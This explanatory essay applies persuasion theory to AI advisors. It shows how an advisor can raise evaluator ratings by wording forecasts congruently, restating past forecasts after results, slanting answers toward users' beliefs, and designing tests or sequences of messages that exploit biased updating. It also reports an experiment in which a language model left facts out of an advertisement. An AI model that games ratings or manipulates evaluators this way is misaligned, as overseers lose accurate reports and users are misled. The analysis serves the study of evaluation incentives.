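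Naming the favorite also makes a forecaster look better before the result is known. The press release *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015) describes eight studies by Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince, on subjects such as basketball games, share prices and whether a book would find a publisher. People who read that something had a 70% chance of happening thought the forecaster more confident, more trustworthy and better prepared than people who read that it had a 30% chance. They also judged the prediction more accurate. But in a game without draws, a 30% chance that one team wins means a 70% chance that the other does, so the two forecasts are equally firm. Bagchi and Ince attribute the difference to people's focus on the event the forecast names, and suggest that pundits and analysts highlight their predictions when the number is high.

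Always naming the favorite, the best rule before the result is known, is therefore also a normal way to talk. An auditor who notices the habit learns very little about whether the advisor learned it from ratings. The habit also doesn't do much harm by itself, since a listener who wants the other outcome's probability can subtract the stated percentage from 100.

The best wording can change if a developer cares about more than the average rating. In Yeung's figures, the rating for "70% chance it will pass" drops to 2.69 when the proposal fails, while the rating for "30% chance it will fail" stays near 3.90. If a developer withdrew every version of an advisor that received many ratings below 3, the remaining version might be one that states the chance of the less likely outcome, even though its average rating was lower.

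### Comparing advisors that word things differently

Ratings are unreliable for comparing advisors who word their forecasts differently. Two advisors could make identical forecasts and still end up with ratings almost a point apart if one always gives the probability of the more likely outcome and the other always gives that of the less likely one. A worse forecaster might even get a higher rating. On Yeung's averages, "70% chance it will pass" has a higher expected rating than "30% chance it will fail" as long as the proposals pass more than about 40% of the time.

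Suppose one advisor says "70% chance it will pass" about a student council's proposals, and only half of them pass. Another advisor, working for a different council, says "30% chance it will fail" about proposals of which 30% do fail. The first advisor's average Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. The second is calibrated and scores 0.21. Yet the first advisor's expected rating is 4.21, and the second's is 3.90. This gap is the same 0.3 points that could be due to chance in Yeung's data, but even equal ratings would mislead anyone choosing between the two, because the second advisor's forecasts are more accurate.

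An advisor can also look good by predicting things that nearly always happen. If crashes happen on 1 day in 100, an advisor with no skill can say "99% chance of no crash today" every morning and predict the outcome correctly on 99 days out of 100.

Consider a market that crashes on 10 of 1,000 days. One advisor says "99% chance of no crash" every day, and the event it names happens on 990 days. A better advisor picks out 40 risky days, which include 8 of the 10 crashes. It says "20% chance of a crash" on those days and "99.8% chance of no crash" on the other 960. Its average Brier score is 0.0084, against 0.0099 for the first advisor (lower is better). But the event it names happens on only 966 days, 8 of the risky days and 958 of the others. An evaluator who only counted how often the named event happened would prefer the first advisor, even though it never warned of a crash.

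The better advisor can recover the lost points by changing its wording. If it says "80% chance of no crash" on the risky days, it names the actual outcome on 32 of them instead of 8, and its total rises to 990. The forecast is the same, and a careful reader can still work out that the danger is twenty times the usual level, but a reader who skims will see "no crash" every day of the year, including the forty days when the warning was useful. Real evaluators also pay some attention to the probability, so counting only whether the named event happened is an extreme case, but any credit for naming the right event gives an advisor an incentive to use this wording.

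### Restating forecasts after the result

Once the result is in, an advisor no longer has to gamble on its wording. It can describe each old forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened. When the proposal passed, it says that it gave passing a 70% chance, and when the proposal failed, it says that it gave failure a 30% chance. If evaluators rate a restated forecast as they would rate the original, the expected rating is

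0.7 × 5.73 + 0.3 × 3.90 = 5.18

This is 0.36 points more than the advisor could expect from naming the favorite beforehand. The whole gain comes from the 30% of forecasts in which the favorite lost. To get the same expected rating without rewording, an advisor that always said "70% chance it will pass" would need 82% of the proposals to pass, about 12 more in every 100 than it forecast.

People reword probabilities this way in conversation without any obvious design. After the 2016 US presidential election, an interviewer reminded the forecaster Nate Silver that his site had put Hillary Clinton's chances at 71% on election night. Silver replied, of Donald Trump, "We had him with a 30 percent chance", and called that a pretty likely occurrence (Harvard Gazette, 2017). Apart from rounding, the two figures describe the same forecast. The interviewer had asked why Trump's victory had surprised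 people, so Trump's chance was the natural one to give.

That makes it hard to object to restating forecasts in general. A table that lists the probability an advisor gave to each actual result puts every forecast in congruent form, which is also the most convenient form for computing a score. Restating becomes a problem when an evaluator forms an impression from such a table and compares it with a rival's forecasts in their original words. For a proposal that failed, the rival's forecast reads "70% chance it will pass", while the advisor's equally bad forecast reads "30% chance it will fail". An advisor that writes its own track record can gain this advantage without stating any false numbers.

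### When nobody sees the result

Many questions that people ask an advisor, such as whether a tax cut raised employment, never get a visible answer. In those cases no frame is congruent, and an evaluator who wants to judge accuracy has little to go on except their existing opinion.

If evaluators imagine each possible outcome and weight it by how likely they think it is, their own probability would replace q in the formula. This is untested, although participants in Experiment 4 who imagined a result gave ratings similar to those from participants who were told the result. An evaluator who gave the bus pass proposal only a 20% chance would rate "70% chance it will pass" at 0.2 × 5.73 + 0.8 × 2.69 = 3.30 on average, and "30% chance it will fail" at 3.90. The advisor would therefore get a higher expected rating by naming the outcome the evaluator expects, even when the advisor believes the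 other is more likely.

The advisor might do even better by changing the forecast itself. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) show why in *Media Bias and Reputation*, using a model of a news firm that wants its readers to think it is accurate. The truth is either L or R, and readers believe it is R with probability θ > 1/2. A high-quality firm always learns the truth and reports it. A normal firm receives a signal that is correct with probability π > θ, and it can report the signal honestly or not. Readers do not know which kind of firm they are reading.

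Take θ = 0.7 and π = 0.8. Readers expect a high-quality firm to report R 70% of the time, because that is how often they expect R to be true. They expect an honest normal firm to report R slightly less often, since some of its signals are wrong:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

A report of R is therefore mild evidence that the firm is high-quality. By Bayes' rule, a reader who initially gives the firm a 50% chance of being high-quality should raise that to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.62), or 53%, after reading R, and lower it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.38), or 44%, after reading L.

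A normal firm now has a reason to report R when its signal is L. It cannot do so every time, because a report of L would then come only from high-quality firms, and the normal firm would want to send that report instead. If readers never learn the truth, the normal firm is indifferent between the two reports when it reports R exactly as often as a high-quality firm would. In the most informative version of this equilibrium, it misreports about 21% of its L signals, and readers should expect its reports to be right 77.9% of the time instead of 80%. The firm slants its reports toward what readers already believe, even though they want only the truth and reason perfectly. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this can leave everyone worse off, including the firm.

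The evidence offered for the starting point is a survey in which nearly 30% of self-described conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News said, compared with less than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were less than 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals. These results fit the model, but a simple preference for agreeable news would explain them about as well.

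The incentive weakens when readers may find out the truth. In the model, a high-quality firm is never wrong, so readers who discover an error know the firm is a normal one. If discovery is likely enough, the normal firm reports honestly. Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for this effect in sports, where results arrive within days. They compared the *New York Times* sports editors' football picks from 1994 to 2000 with the betting odds. The editors picked the New York Giants more often than average and the New York Jets less often, so they showed no general favoritism toward the home teams. A probability forecast is harder to prove wrong than a definite prediction, because a proposal's failure does not prove that "70% chance it will pass" was wrong.

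When readers disagree with each other, each firm in the model can serve one group and slant its news toward that group's views. A news firm has to choose a group, but an AI advisor that answers each user separately could slant each answer toward that user's views. Trained AI models do tend to agree with users, as a later section discusses.

In this model, a firm slants its report by changing the content, reporting R when its evidence supports L. Gentzkow and Shapiro intend slant to cover subtler methods too. They begin with accounts of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra from Fox News, the *New York Times* and Al Jazeera. The three accounts drew on the same facts but left very different impressions through selection and choice of words.

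What evaluators can do about a slanted probability forecast depends on whether the advisor slanted the content or only the wording. Showing evaluators the outcomes makes it riskier for an advisor to slant its probabilities, but it doesn't remove the reward for wording, because evaluators also learn which frame matched the outcome. An evaluator who follows Bayes' rule perfectly will ignore an uninformative frame but still reward an advisor for agreeing with them.

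## Persuasion theory for receivers who update their beliefs wrongly

Human evaluators make mistakes with probabilities, and economists have worked out how much a sender can gain from some of these mistakes. Their models build on Kamenica and Gentzkow's, which assumes that the receiver makes no such mistakes.

Suppose an evaluator will rely on an advisor next season only if it thinks the advisor is at least 60% likely to be skilled. The advisor doesn't know whether it is skilled, and both it and the evaluator initially put the chance at 25%. The advisor can choose which forecasting test it takes. If it takes no test, the evaluator never relies on it. If it takes a test that perfectly separates skilled advisors from weak ones, there is a 25% chance that the evaluator will rely on it. Some imperfect tests would raise that chance above 25%.

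### The best test for a careful evaluator

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits in advance to a signaling scheme, a rule for which message to send in each state of the world. The receiver knows the rule, which in this example is the test's pass rates for skilled and weak advisors. A trained AI system that answers everyone using the same fixed patterns comes closer to such a commitment than most people do, although its users seldom know those patterns.

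If the evaluator follows Bayes' rule, the possible posteriors must average to the prior, weighted by how often each occurs. Passing a test can therefore raise the evaluator's belief only if failing it would lower that belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction, since for any set of posteriors with the right average, there is a test that produces it. The advisor can therefore work out which of these posteriors it wants and then design a test to produce them.

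Let s be the share of cases in which the evaluator's posterior reaches 60%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.60 × s to the average posterior, which has to equal 0.25, so s can be at most 0.25 / 0.60, or about 42%. The advisor reaches this limit with a test that every skilled advisor passes and that weak advisors pass two times in nine. The chance of a pass is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/9 = 41.7%, and a pass raises the evaluator's belief to exactly 0.25 / 0.417 = 60%. A failure proves that the advisor is weak. A harder test would convince the evaluator less often, and an easier one would never convince them, because a pass would leave their belief below 60%.

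Concavification gives the same answer from a graph. The horizontal axis shows the evaluator's belief, and the vertical axis shows the advisor's payoff, which is 1 if the evaluator relies on the advisor and 0 otherwise. The payoff curve is flat at 0 until a belief of 60%, where it jumps to 1. A straight line between two points on this curve represents a scheme that produces the beliefs at those points, and the line's height at the prior is the scheme's average payoff. The advisor's highest possible average payoff is therefore the height, at the prior, of the smallest concave function lying on or above the curve. This function rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 60%, then stays flat. At the prior of 25%, its height is 0.25 / 0.60.

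### When the evaluator distorts the posterior

In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2020; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2022), de Clippel and Zhang extended this method to receivers who update wrongly. They consider receivers whose belief, for a given prior, is always the same function of the correct posterior. This function may push beliefs up, down or toward some favorite value, but all messages that justify the same posterior must lead to the same belief.

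Concavification still works for such a receiver. The sender replaces the payoff at each correct posterior with the payoff from the receiver's action at the corresponding distorted belief, then finds the smallest concave function that lies on or above this new curve. The correct posteriors must still average to the prior, because the bias affects what the receiver believes after seeing a test result, not how often each result occurs.

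The simplest case is linear under-reaction, in which the evaluator moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior:

belief = (1 − α) × prior + α × posterior

With α = 1 the evaluator follows Bayes' rule, and with α = 0 the evaluator never learns anything. If α = 0.7, the advisor needs a correct posterior of 75% to bring the evaluator to 60%, because 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.60. The advisor's best success rate falls from 42% to 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. If α is below about 0.47, even conclusive proof of skill leaves the evaluator below 60%, so no single test can succeed.

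Grether's rule, which dates from 1980, is the most common specification in this literature. It is easiest to read in odds, where a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3:

new odds = (prior odds)^c × (likelihood ratio)^b

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if the advisor is skilled, divided by its probability if the advisor is weak. Under Bayes' rule, both exponents, b and c, equal 1. An evaluator gives the evidence too little weight if b is below 1 and too much if b is above 1. An evaluator with c below 1 gives too little weight to the starting probability, which is called base-rate neglect.

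Under base-rate neglect with c = 0.5, a message containing no information moves the evaluator from 25% to about 37%, because the evaluator uses the square root of the prior odds, 0.58 instead of 1/3. If the evaluator's cutoff were 35% instead of 60%, an empty message would be enough to reach it. De Clippel and Zhang therefore measure the sender's gain against saying nothing, which leaves the prior unchanged, rather than against sending an uninformative message.

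These biases also affect how well the evaluator's decisions turn out. Suppose the evaluator gains 2 points by relying on a skilled advisor and loses 3 by relying on a weak one. The break-even belief is then a 60% chance that the advisor is skilled. The table shows the results when the advisor chooses its best single test for each kind of evaluator.

| Evaluator | Correct posterior needed | Advisor's success rate | Evaluator's average gain |
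|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 60% | 42% | 0 |
| Linear under-reaction, α = 0.7 | 75% | 33% | +0.25 |
| Grether, too little weight on evidence (b = 0.5) | 87% | 29% | +0.39 |
| Grether, too much weight on evidence (b = 2) | 41% | 60% | −0.56 |
| Grether, base-rate neglect (c = 0.5) | 46% | 54% | −0.37 |

The careful evaluator gains nothing from the test, because the advisor makes it just hard enough for that evaluator to break even. The evaluator who under-reacts does better, because the advisor has to choose a harder test. Every skilled advisor still passes, but the share of weak advisors who pass falls by half. De Clippel and Zhang found the same effect for a customer biased against a product. Up to a point, the bias forces the seller to recommend the product only when it suits the customer well.

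An evaluator with α = 0.4 would reject every advisor, however good, and so gain nothing from the test. But linear under-reaction can't make the evaluator worse off than having no test, because any evidence that persuades someone who discounts it would also persuade someone who doesn't. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for every level of bias in its own model. The guarantee doesn't extend to all biases. In the last two rows of the table, an evaluator who overweights evidence or neglects base rates would have been better off not looking at the result.

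An advisor usually faces many evaluators whose biases differ. De Clippel and Zhang show that the sender can average its payoff over the possible distortions and concavify the average. Suppose half the evaluators follow Bayes' rule, half under-react with α = 0.7, and all of them see the same test. A test aimed at the first group succeeds 42% of the time but persuades only that half, so on average it persuades 21% of evaluators. A test aimed at the second group succeeds 33% of the time and persuades everyone when it does. The advisor therefore chooses the harder test, and the evaluators who follow Bayes' rule benefit from the others' bias.

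### Why no bias is easiest to exploit in every case

De Clippel and Zhang prove that under-reaction is always bad for a sender who cares only about what the receiver does, such as an advisor that simply wants people to rely on it. This fails when the sender also cares about the truth, although the table might suggest that it holds for every sender.

In their counterexample, a manager can assign a risky project to Abe, assign it to Bob or drop it. The project is equally likely to be good or bad, and Abe designs the study that will inform the manager. If Abe gets the project, he gains 1 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. Bob would amplify the manager's profits and losses, so the manager picks Bob if the project seems more than 80% likely to be good. Abe therefore wants the manager to be confident enough to give him the project, but not so confident that Bob gets it.

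If the manager follows Bayes' rule, Abe's best study produces a posterior of 80% five times in eight and otherwise shows the project is bad. Abe's expected payoff is 5/8 × (0.8 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.25. A manager who instead moves only 90% of the way from the prior to the correct posterior reaches a belief of 80% when the correct posterior is 83.3%. Abe can then run a more accurate study without losing the project to Bob. This study favors the project three times in five, so the manager's bias raises Abe's expected payoff to 3/5 × (0.833 − 2 × 0.167) = 0.30.

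In general, if two distortions differ, and each always turns different posteriors into different beliefs, then each is better for the sender in at least one problem. This includes the case where one of the two is Bayes' rule, so a biased receiver is not in general easier or harder to persuade than one who updates correctly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) restates the result for work with AI and concludes that no single distortion function gives the best strategy in every setting. Predicting how an AI advisor will exploit its evaluators therefore requires knowing what the advisor is rewarded for as well as how the evaluators err.

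### When a bare recommendation is not enough

With a careful receiver, a sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If two messages both lead the evaluator to accept a bet, the sender can merge them into one message, "accept the bet", and the evaluator will still accept. Economists call this the revelation principle. It holds because merging two messages averages their posteriors, and if accepting is best at both posteriors, it is also best at the average.

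Distorted beliefs can break this reasoning. Suppose three teams, A, B and C, are equally likely to win a tournament, and an evaluator will bet against C if C's chance seems to be 25% or less. The advisor has two messages. It always sends the first if A is going to win, never if B is, and half the time if C is. It sends the second in all other cases. Either message leaves C's correct probability at one third:

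0.5 / (1 + 0 + 0.5) = 1/3

An evaluator who squares the likelihoods (Grether's rule with b = 2) instead gives C a probability of 0.25 / (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 20%, and bets against C whichever message arrives. If the advisor merges the two messages into "bet against C", it sends that recommendation every time, so the evaluator learns nothing, keeps the probability of C at one third and does not bet.

De Clippel and Zhang show that the principle holds, roughly, when the distortion turns straight lines between beliefs into straight lines, as linear under-reaction does. With three or more states, Grether's rule does this only if b = 1, so the principle still holds under base-rate neglect by itself. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, found a similar asymmetry in a more general version of Grether's rule. How the receiver distorts the prior makes no qualitative difference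 to the sender's best scheme, but how the receiver distorts the evidence can change which states the sender fully reveals.

An audit that records only an advisor's recommendations could therefore miss how the advisor persuades people. In the tournament example, the advisor always makes the same recommendation, and its whole influence comes from the two different reasons it gives.

### What repeated messages add

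So far the advisor could send only one message, but people often consult an AI system over a long conversation. Extra messages don't give the advisor more influence over a careful evaluator, because one message can produce the same posteriors as any sequence, but they can give it more influence over a biased one.

Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study receivers who apply their bias after each message and then treat the resulting belief as their new prior. In one example, a judge initially thinks there is a 25% chance that a defendant is guilty, will convict at 50%, and moves only halfway to the correct posterior each time. With a single investigation, the prosecutor can win a conviction one time in three. But when the investigation proves innocence, the judge's belief falls only to 12.5%. The prosecutor can then keep ordering tests that are nearly always right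 but have a small chance of wrongly pointing to guilt, and enough wrong results will eventually bring the judge to 50%.

The same thing can happen to the evaluator with α = 0.7. The advisor's best single test succeeds one third of the time. Everyone who fails it is weak, but the evaluator still puts their chance of skill at 0.3 × 0.25 = 7.5%. Passing a second test, which skilled advisors always pass and weak ones pass about once in 58 attempts, is just enough to raise that estimate to 60%. Offering this test to those who failed the first raises the success rate from 33.3% to 34.5%, and all the added successes come from weak advisors.

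Azrieli and Das also show that this power is limited. If the advisor is weak, the evaluator's belief that it is skilled cannot rise on average, however many messages the evaluator receives. A belief that starts at 25% can therefore reach 60% for at most 0.25 / 0.60, or about 42%, of weak advisors. Even if every skilled advisor succeeds, the overall success rate cannot exceed 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.417, or about 56%, which is still higher than the 42% possible with a careful evaluator.

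When the advisor and evaluator want the same thing, repeating the truth can also help the evaluator by correcting their caution. An evaluator with α = 0.7 who required a belief of 80% would reject a skilled advisor after one conclusive proof, which would raise their belief only to 77.5%. A second proof would raise it to 93%, enough to accept the advisor.

The order of messages matters too. Suppose an evaluator starts at 50%, moves only halfway to the correct posterior after each signal, and receives one favorable and one unfavorable signal, each right 75% of the time. The evaluator ends at 49.1% if the favorable signal comes first and at 50.9% if it comes last. Correct updating would give 50% in either order. Because the final belief depends on more than the correct posterior, the advisor cannot find its best sequence by concavifying a single curve.

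Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, used a property called divisibility to identify which biases make timing matter. A rule is divisible if the receiver ends up with the same belief whether two signals arrive together or one after the other. Under some technical conditions, the sender gets the same value from one message as from two in every problem exactly when the receiver's rule is divisible. Grether's rule is divisible only if c = 1, so an evaluator who merely overweights or underweights evidence gives the advisor no reason to spread it out. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, reached a similar result under different assumptions. They also showed that the usual ranking of tests, in which adding noise to a test makes it less useful, has a consistent counterpart only for divisible rules.

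An evaluator who neglects base rates is the most exposed. With c = 0.5, successive empty messages raise the evaluator's belief from 25% to 37%, then 43%, then 47%, and eventually close to 50%. The advisor can then take an easy test that two thirds of weak advisors pass, and succeed about 75% of the time. In Kobayashi's version, where the cutoff is 50%, the success rate approaches 100%. Kobayashi calls such outcomes unnatural in some contexts and suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different rule. People probably do not drift toward even odds each time they hear an empty message, so the prediction is stronger evidence against applying the rule repeatedly than evidence of a real danger.

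The gains also depend on how people carry a bias from one message to the next, which is less settled than the mathematics. Azrieli and Das point out that if people kept track of the evidence correctly and distorted only their final belief, the sender would gain nothing from repetition. Their main model assumes that a person's previous belief fully determines how they update next, but they cite an experiment in which this did not hold for many people.

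### Why a fixed distortion cannot represent framing

None of these models can explain why an evaluator would rate "30% chance A loses" above "70% chance A wins" after A's defeat. Suppose the advisor gives some content, and the match then has some result. Call the two together E. Suppose also that the advisor uses a particular wording with probability k, and that k does not depend on whether the advisor is skilled. The probability of seeing E in that wording is then k × P(E | state), and Bayes' rule gives

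P(state | E, wording) = k × P(E | state) × P(state) / (k × P(E)) = P(state | E)

The k cancels, so both wordings give the same correct posterior. A fixed distortion turns each posterior into exactly one belief, so the evaluator's belief, and any action or rating based on it, must also be the same.

No distortion function can represent the biased evaluator from the first section, because it would have to turn a correct posterior of one third into both one half and one quarter. De Clippel and Zhang's characterization also excludes this evaluator. They prove that a rule belongs to their class if and only if the only thing about a message that affects the receiver's belief is how its likelihood compares across states, so the message's label cannot matter.

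A stronger bias does not help the advisor gain from wording, since the argument applies to every distortion function. Differences between evaluators do not help either, because each person would still respond to both wordings alike. The same is true of repeated messages. If two conversations differ only in wording, the evaluator starts each step with the same belief in both and receives equivalent evidence, so the beliefs stay equal.

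The proof assumes that wording carries no information about the advisor's skill. If wording does carry such information, k depends on the state and no longer cancels. Different wordings can then lead to different beliefs even under a fixed distortion, but the effect is not purely one of framing.

Some mistakes outside this class are closer to framing. An evaluator with correlation neglect treats two copies of the same evidence as independent. If the evidence is three times as likely to come from a skilled advisor as from an unskilled one, one copy should raise the evaluator's belief that the advisor is skilled from 25% to 50%, and a second copy should add nothing. This evaluator counts it twice and reaches 75%. De Clippel and Zhang show that no fixed distortion can represent correlation neglect, because the belief depends on how the sender packages the evidence. They discuss research by Levy,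 Moreno de Barreda and Razin, who find that a sender with enough correlated messages can get nearly everything it wants from such a receiver. But correlation neglect depends on how many messages there are and how they are related, so it predicts no difference between two single sentences with the same content. To represent that difference, the distortion has to depend on the wording.

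## Adding wording to the persuasion model

Suppose the unknown state is whether an AI advisor is reliable, and the evidence is its record of past forecasts and results. An evaluator reads the record, then approves or rejects the advisor. With a single fixed distortion, the wording of the record would not affect the evaluator's belief. If each frame has its own distortion, the same record can produce one belief in congruent wording and another in incongruent wording.

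The advisor now has an extra choice. For each correct posterior p, it can compare its frames and use the one that pays best:

best payoff at p = the largest value, over all frames f, of payoff(D_f(p))

Here D_f is the distortion for frame f. If the record is fixed, the advisor's expected payoff is the average of this quantity over the posteriors the record can produce. If the advisor can also design the evidence, it concavifies the new curve. The formula assumes that the evaluator infers nothing from the advisor's choice of frame.

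### An example with two wordings

The numbers in this example are invented. The evaluator starts with a 50% belief that the advisor is reliable and approves it if that belief reaches 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Congruent wording makes the evaluator's odds 1.5 times the correct odds, and incongruent wording divides the correct odds by 1.5. The evaluator therefore approves the advisor with congruent wording if the correct odds are at least 1 to 1, a posterior of 50%. With incongruent wording, the correct odds must be at least 2.25 to 1, a posterior of about 69%.

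Suppose the advisor's record will justify a posterior of 35% half the time, 55% a quarter of the time and 75% a quarter of the time, which averages to the prior of 50%. The evaluator approves the advisor only at 75% if the wording is incongruent, but at both 55% and 75% if it is congruent.

| Wording | Correct posterior needed | Approval, fixed record | Chance an approved advisor is reliable | Approval, designed evidence |
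|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 50% | 50% | 65% | 100% |
| No frame effect | 60% | 25% | 75% | 83% |
| Incongruent | 69% | 25% | 75% | 72% |

With the fixed record, congruent wording doubles the approval rate. It raises the share of reliable advisors who win approval from 37.5% to 65%, and the share of unreliable ones from 12.5% to 35%. If the evaluator gains 2 points from approving a reliable advisor and loses 3 from approving an unreliable one, the evaluator's average gain falls from 0.19 to 0.13 points. That is still more than the evaluator would gain by rejecting everyone, but less than by ignoring the wording.

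Incongruent wording does no harm here compared with no frame effect, because none of the three posteriors lies between 60% and 69%. Wording changes a decision only when the record falls between the cutoffs for the two frames, so a very bad record fails and a very good one passes whatever the wording.

The last column of the table shows what happens when the advisor can also choose its test. As before, the best approval rate is the prior divided by the cutoff, up to 100%. Without a frame effect, the advisor picks a test that all reliable advisors and two thirds of unreliable ones pass. With congruent wording, it can answer questions so easy that reliable and unreliable advisors would give the same forecasts. The correct posterior stays at 50%, but the wording raises the evaluator's belief to 60%, so the evaluator approves everyone and loses half a point on average. With incongruent wording,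 the advisor has to take a harder test, and the evaluator gains a third of a point.

The advisor in this example words its record after the results are in. If it has to choose the words beforehand, it can name the favorite each time. Suppose most favorites won in the two better records and most lost in the worst one. Suppose also that the evaluator classifies each record by whether most of its forecasts are congruent or incongruent. Naming the favorite then makes the two better records congruent, and those are the only ones where congruent wording could help. The worst record becomes incongruent, but the evaluator would have rejected it anyway. The advisor reaches the same 50% approval rate without rewording any forecasts after the results.

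The factor of 1.5 matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it. Yeung's participants rated the accuracy of single forecasts, and Collins and Mandel's rated an advisor's credibility. Neither rating converts into odds that an advisor is reliable. An experiment could show two groups the same record in different wordings and ask each group how probable it is that the advisor is reliable. If the answers averaged 60% and 40%, the odds would differ by a factor of 2.25, as the example assumes.

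The example also applies the factor once to the whole record. If the evaluator applied it after every forecast, ten congruent forecasts would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise a 50% belief to 98% without any evidence of skill. Using one distortion for each frame is therefore a better model of an evaluator who reads a finished record than of one who follows the advisor match by match.

### Frames that set the starting belief

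Evidence and wording both multiply the odds, so their order doesn't matter. The evaluator in the example therefore behaves exactly like a careful person who started at 60% after congruent wording or 40% after incongruent wording. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of frames that work this way. In its model, the sender first picks a frame, which gives the receiver a prior. The sender then sends signals according to a signaling scheme, and the receiver updates on them by Bayes' rule.

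The sender has to choose the frame before learning the state, so the frame carries no information about the state. In the running example, a clothing brand uses one slogan for a whole product line and offers different discounts on different products. The slogan is the frame, and the discounts are signals because they can depend on a product's quality.

If the signaling scheme is fixed and the sender chooses only the frame, a tiny change in the receiver's prior can change the result greatly. Dütting and colleagues illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. (Their text swaps the guilty and the innocent, but the version here fits their numbers.) The judge initially puts the chance of guilt at 33%. The prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones, so a recommendation raises the judge's belief to 49.6%, just short of the 50% needed to convict. If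 the prosecutor's style of argument moves the judge's prior to one third, the same recommendation raises the belief to exactly 50%, and the conviction rate jumps from zero to about 66%.

The approval rate for the fixed record in the reliability example jumps in the same way. If congruent wording multiplied the odds by 1.22, the rate would stay at 25%. At 1.23 it would rise to 50% and stay there until the factor reached about 2.8, when even the worst record would pass. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps almost always exist when at least one of the scheme's signals could occur in every state. Real forecasting records meet that condition, since a lucky unreliable advisor can produce nearly any record that a reliable one can.

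An auditor who tries two wordings on a handful of records could therefore find no difference in approvals, even though the wording would change the decision on other records. Approvals change in jumps because a single evaluator makes a yes-or-no decision. The auditor could detect smaller shifts with ratings from 1 to 9 or with a large group of evaluators who have different cutoffs.

### Why choosing only the frame can be hard

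An advisor with two wordings, or frames, can try both and keep the better one. Dütting and colleagues show that this works for any list of frames, in time proportional to the length of the list. They also show that the advisor never gains by picking frames at random, because the average result across frames can't be better than the result from the best frame.

The sender's problem becomes hard when the sender can choose from a continuous range of priors over many states. The receiver interprets every signal using the same prior, so a prior that makes one signal persuasive may weaken another. Dütting and colleagues show that the sender's problem is equivalent to a version of a known game theory problem, in which a leader commits to one strategy against followers of several types. Each signal corresponds to a type of follower. Finding the leader's best strategy is NP-hard, so a fast general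 method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that seem to require exhaustive search. Unless such methods exist, no algorithm can get as close as desired to the best frame in time that grows only moderately with the problem's size and the precision required.

The result applies to the worst case and to a sender who wants a nearly optimal frame. It offers little protection against an advisor that chooses between "A wins" and "A loses", or one that tries a few hundred phrasings and keeps the best.

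### Choosing the frame and the signals together

The jumps disappear when the sender can adjust the signals to suit the frame. In the reliability example, if the wording multiplies the odds by k, the advisor's best approval rate with designed evidence is (k + 1.5) / 3, capped at 100%. Raising k from 1.22 to 1.23 adds a third of a percentage point instead of 25 points. Dütting and colleagues prove that the sender's best payoff is continuous in the receiver's prior whenever that prior gives every state some probability.

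The best achievable approval rate changes continuously with k, but a test designed for one value of k can fail completely if the true value is slightly lower. This is because the best test leaves the evaluator exactly at the cutoff. Suppose the advisor believes k is 1.2 and designs a test with a 90% approval rate. If k is really 1.19, a pass leaves the evaluator just below the 60% cutoff, so the approval rate is zero. The advisor can avoid this by designing the test as if k were 1.15, which lowers the approval rate only to about 88%. Dütting and colleagues show that a small safety margin like this generally reduces the sender's payoff only slightly.

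The joint problem is also easier to approximate. The receiver's prior affects the sender's payoff only by determining which recommendations the receiver will follow. Dütting and colleagues prove that some prior on a fairly coarse grid gives the sender nearly the same payoff as the best prior, provided the receiver will follow recommendations that are very slightly worse than the alternative. An algorithm can therefore try each prior on the grid and find the best signals for it by solving a standard optimization problem. For a given precision, its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. They leave open how hard the problem is to solve exactly.

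If frames can produce any belief, and the sender cares only about what the receiver does, the sender should choose a frame that already makes the desired action look best and then reveal nothing. The advisor with congruent wording and a meaningless test does the same thing, using wording in place of evidence.

### What the language-model experiments found

Dütting and colleagues also used language models to search for good frames. They invented Himalaya, an outdoor clothing brand targeting fashion-conscious shoppers, and started from a real Patagonia slogan and product description. The state was whether a product was chic or functional, and durable or not.

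The researchers first checked whether a model could predict what a description would lead shoppers to believe. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each estimated the four probabilities ten times. For comparison, 55 people recruited online read the Patagonia text and judged which category in each pair a typical target shopper would think more likely. The researchers converted these choices into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human ones. Claude's differed more but put the categories in the same order.

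In each round of the search, a language model wrote a slogan and a description, GPT-5.2 estimated the resulting beliefs, and a solver found the most profitable way to use discounts. Another model checked the text for false claims. The writing model then received the profit multiplied by the accuracy score, along with some explanation, and tried again. Claude and GPT-5.2 were each used as the writing model, and both scored higher than the Patagonia text. Claude made bolder changes between rounds and reached a higher score than GPT-5.2.

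The gain was measured with simulated shoppers, whose beliefs GPT-5.2 supplied throughout the search. The human comparison covered only the starting text, so it shows that GPT-5.2 can estimate beliefs after one description. The search depends on GPT-5.2 predicting how those beliefs change with the wording, which the comparison didn't test.

The rewritten advertisements also differed from the original in content. Patagonia's description states that the jacket is waterproof and names the standard it meets. Claude's best version leaves out waterproofing and promises clean lines and contemporary cuts; the instructions had allowed the model to omit facts. *Non-Bayesian Information Design* (Lin, 2026) describes an earlier house-buying case study in which a language model wrote sentences about an estate agent that were tailored to a particular buyer and were not in the agent's profile. An AI system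 rewarded for the effect of its wording may also change the content unless something prevents it.

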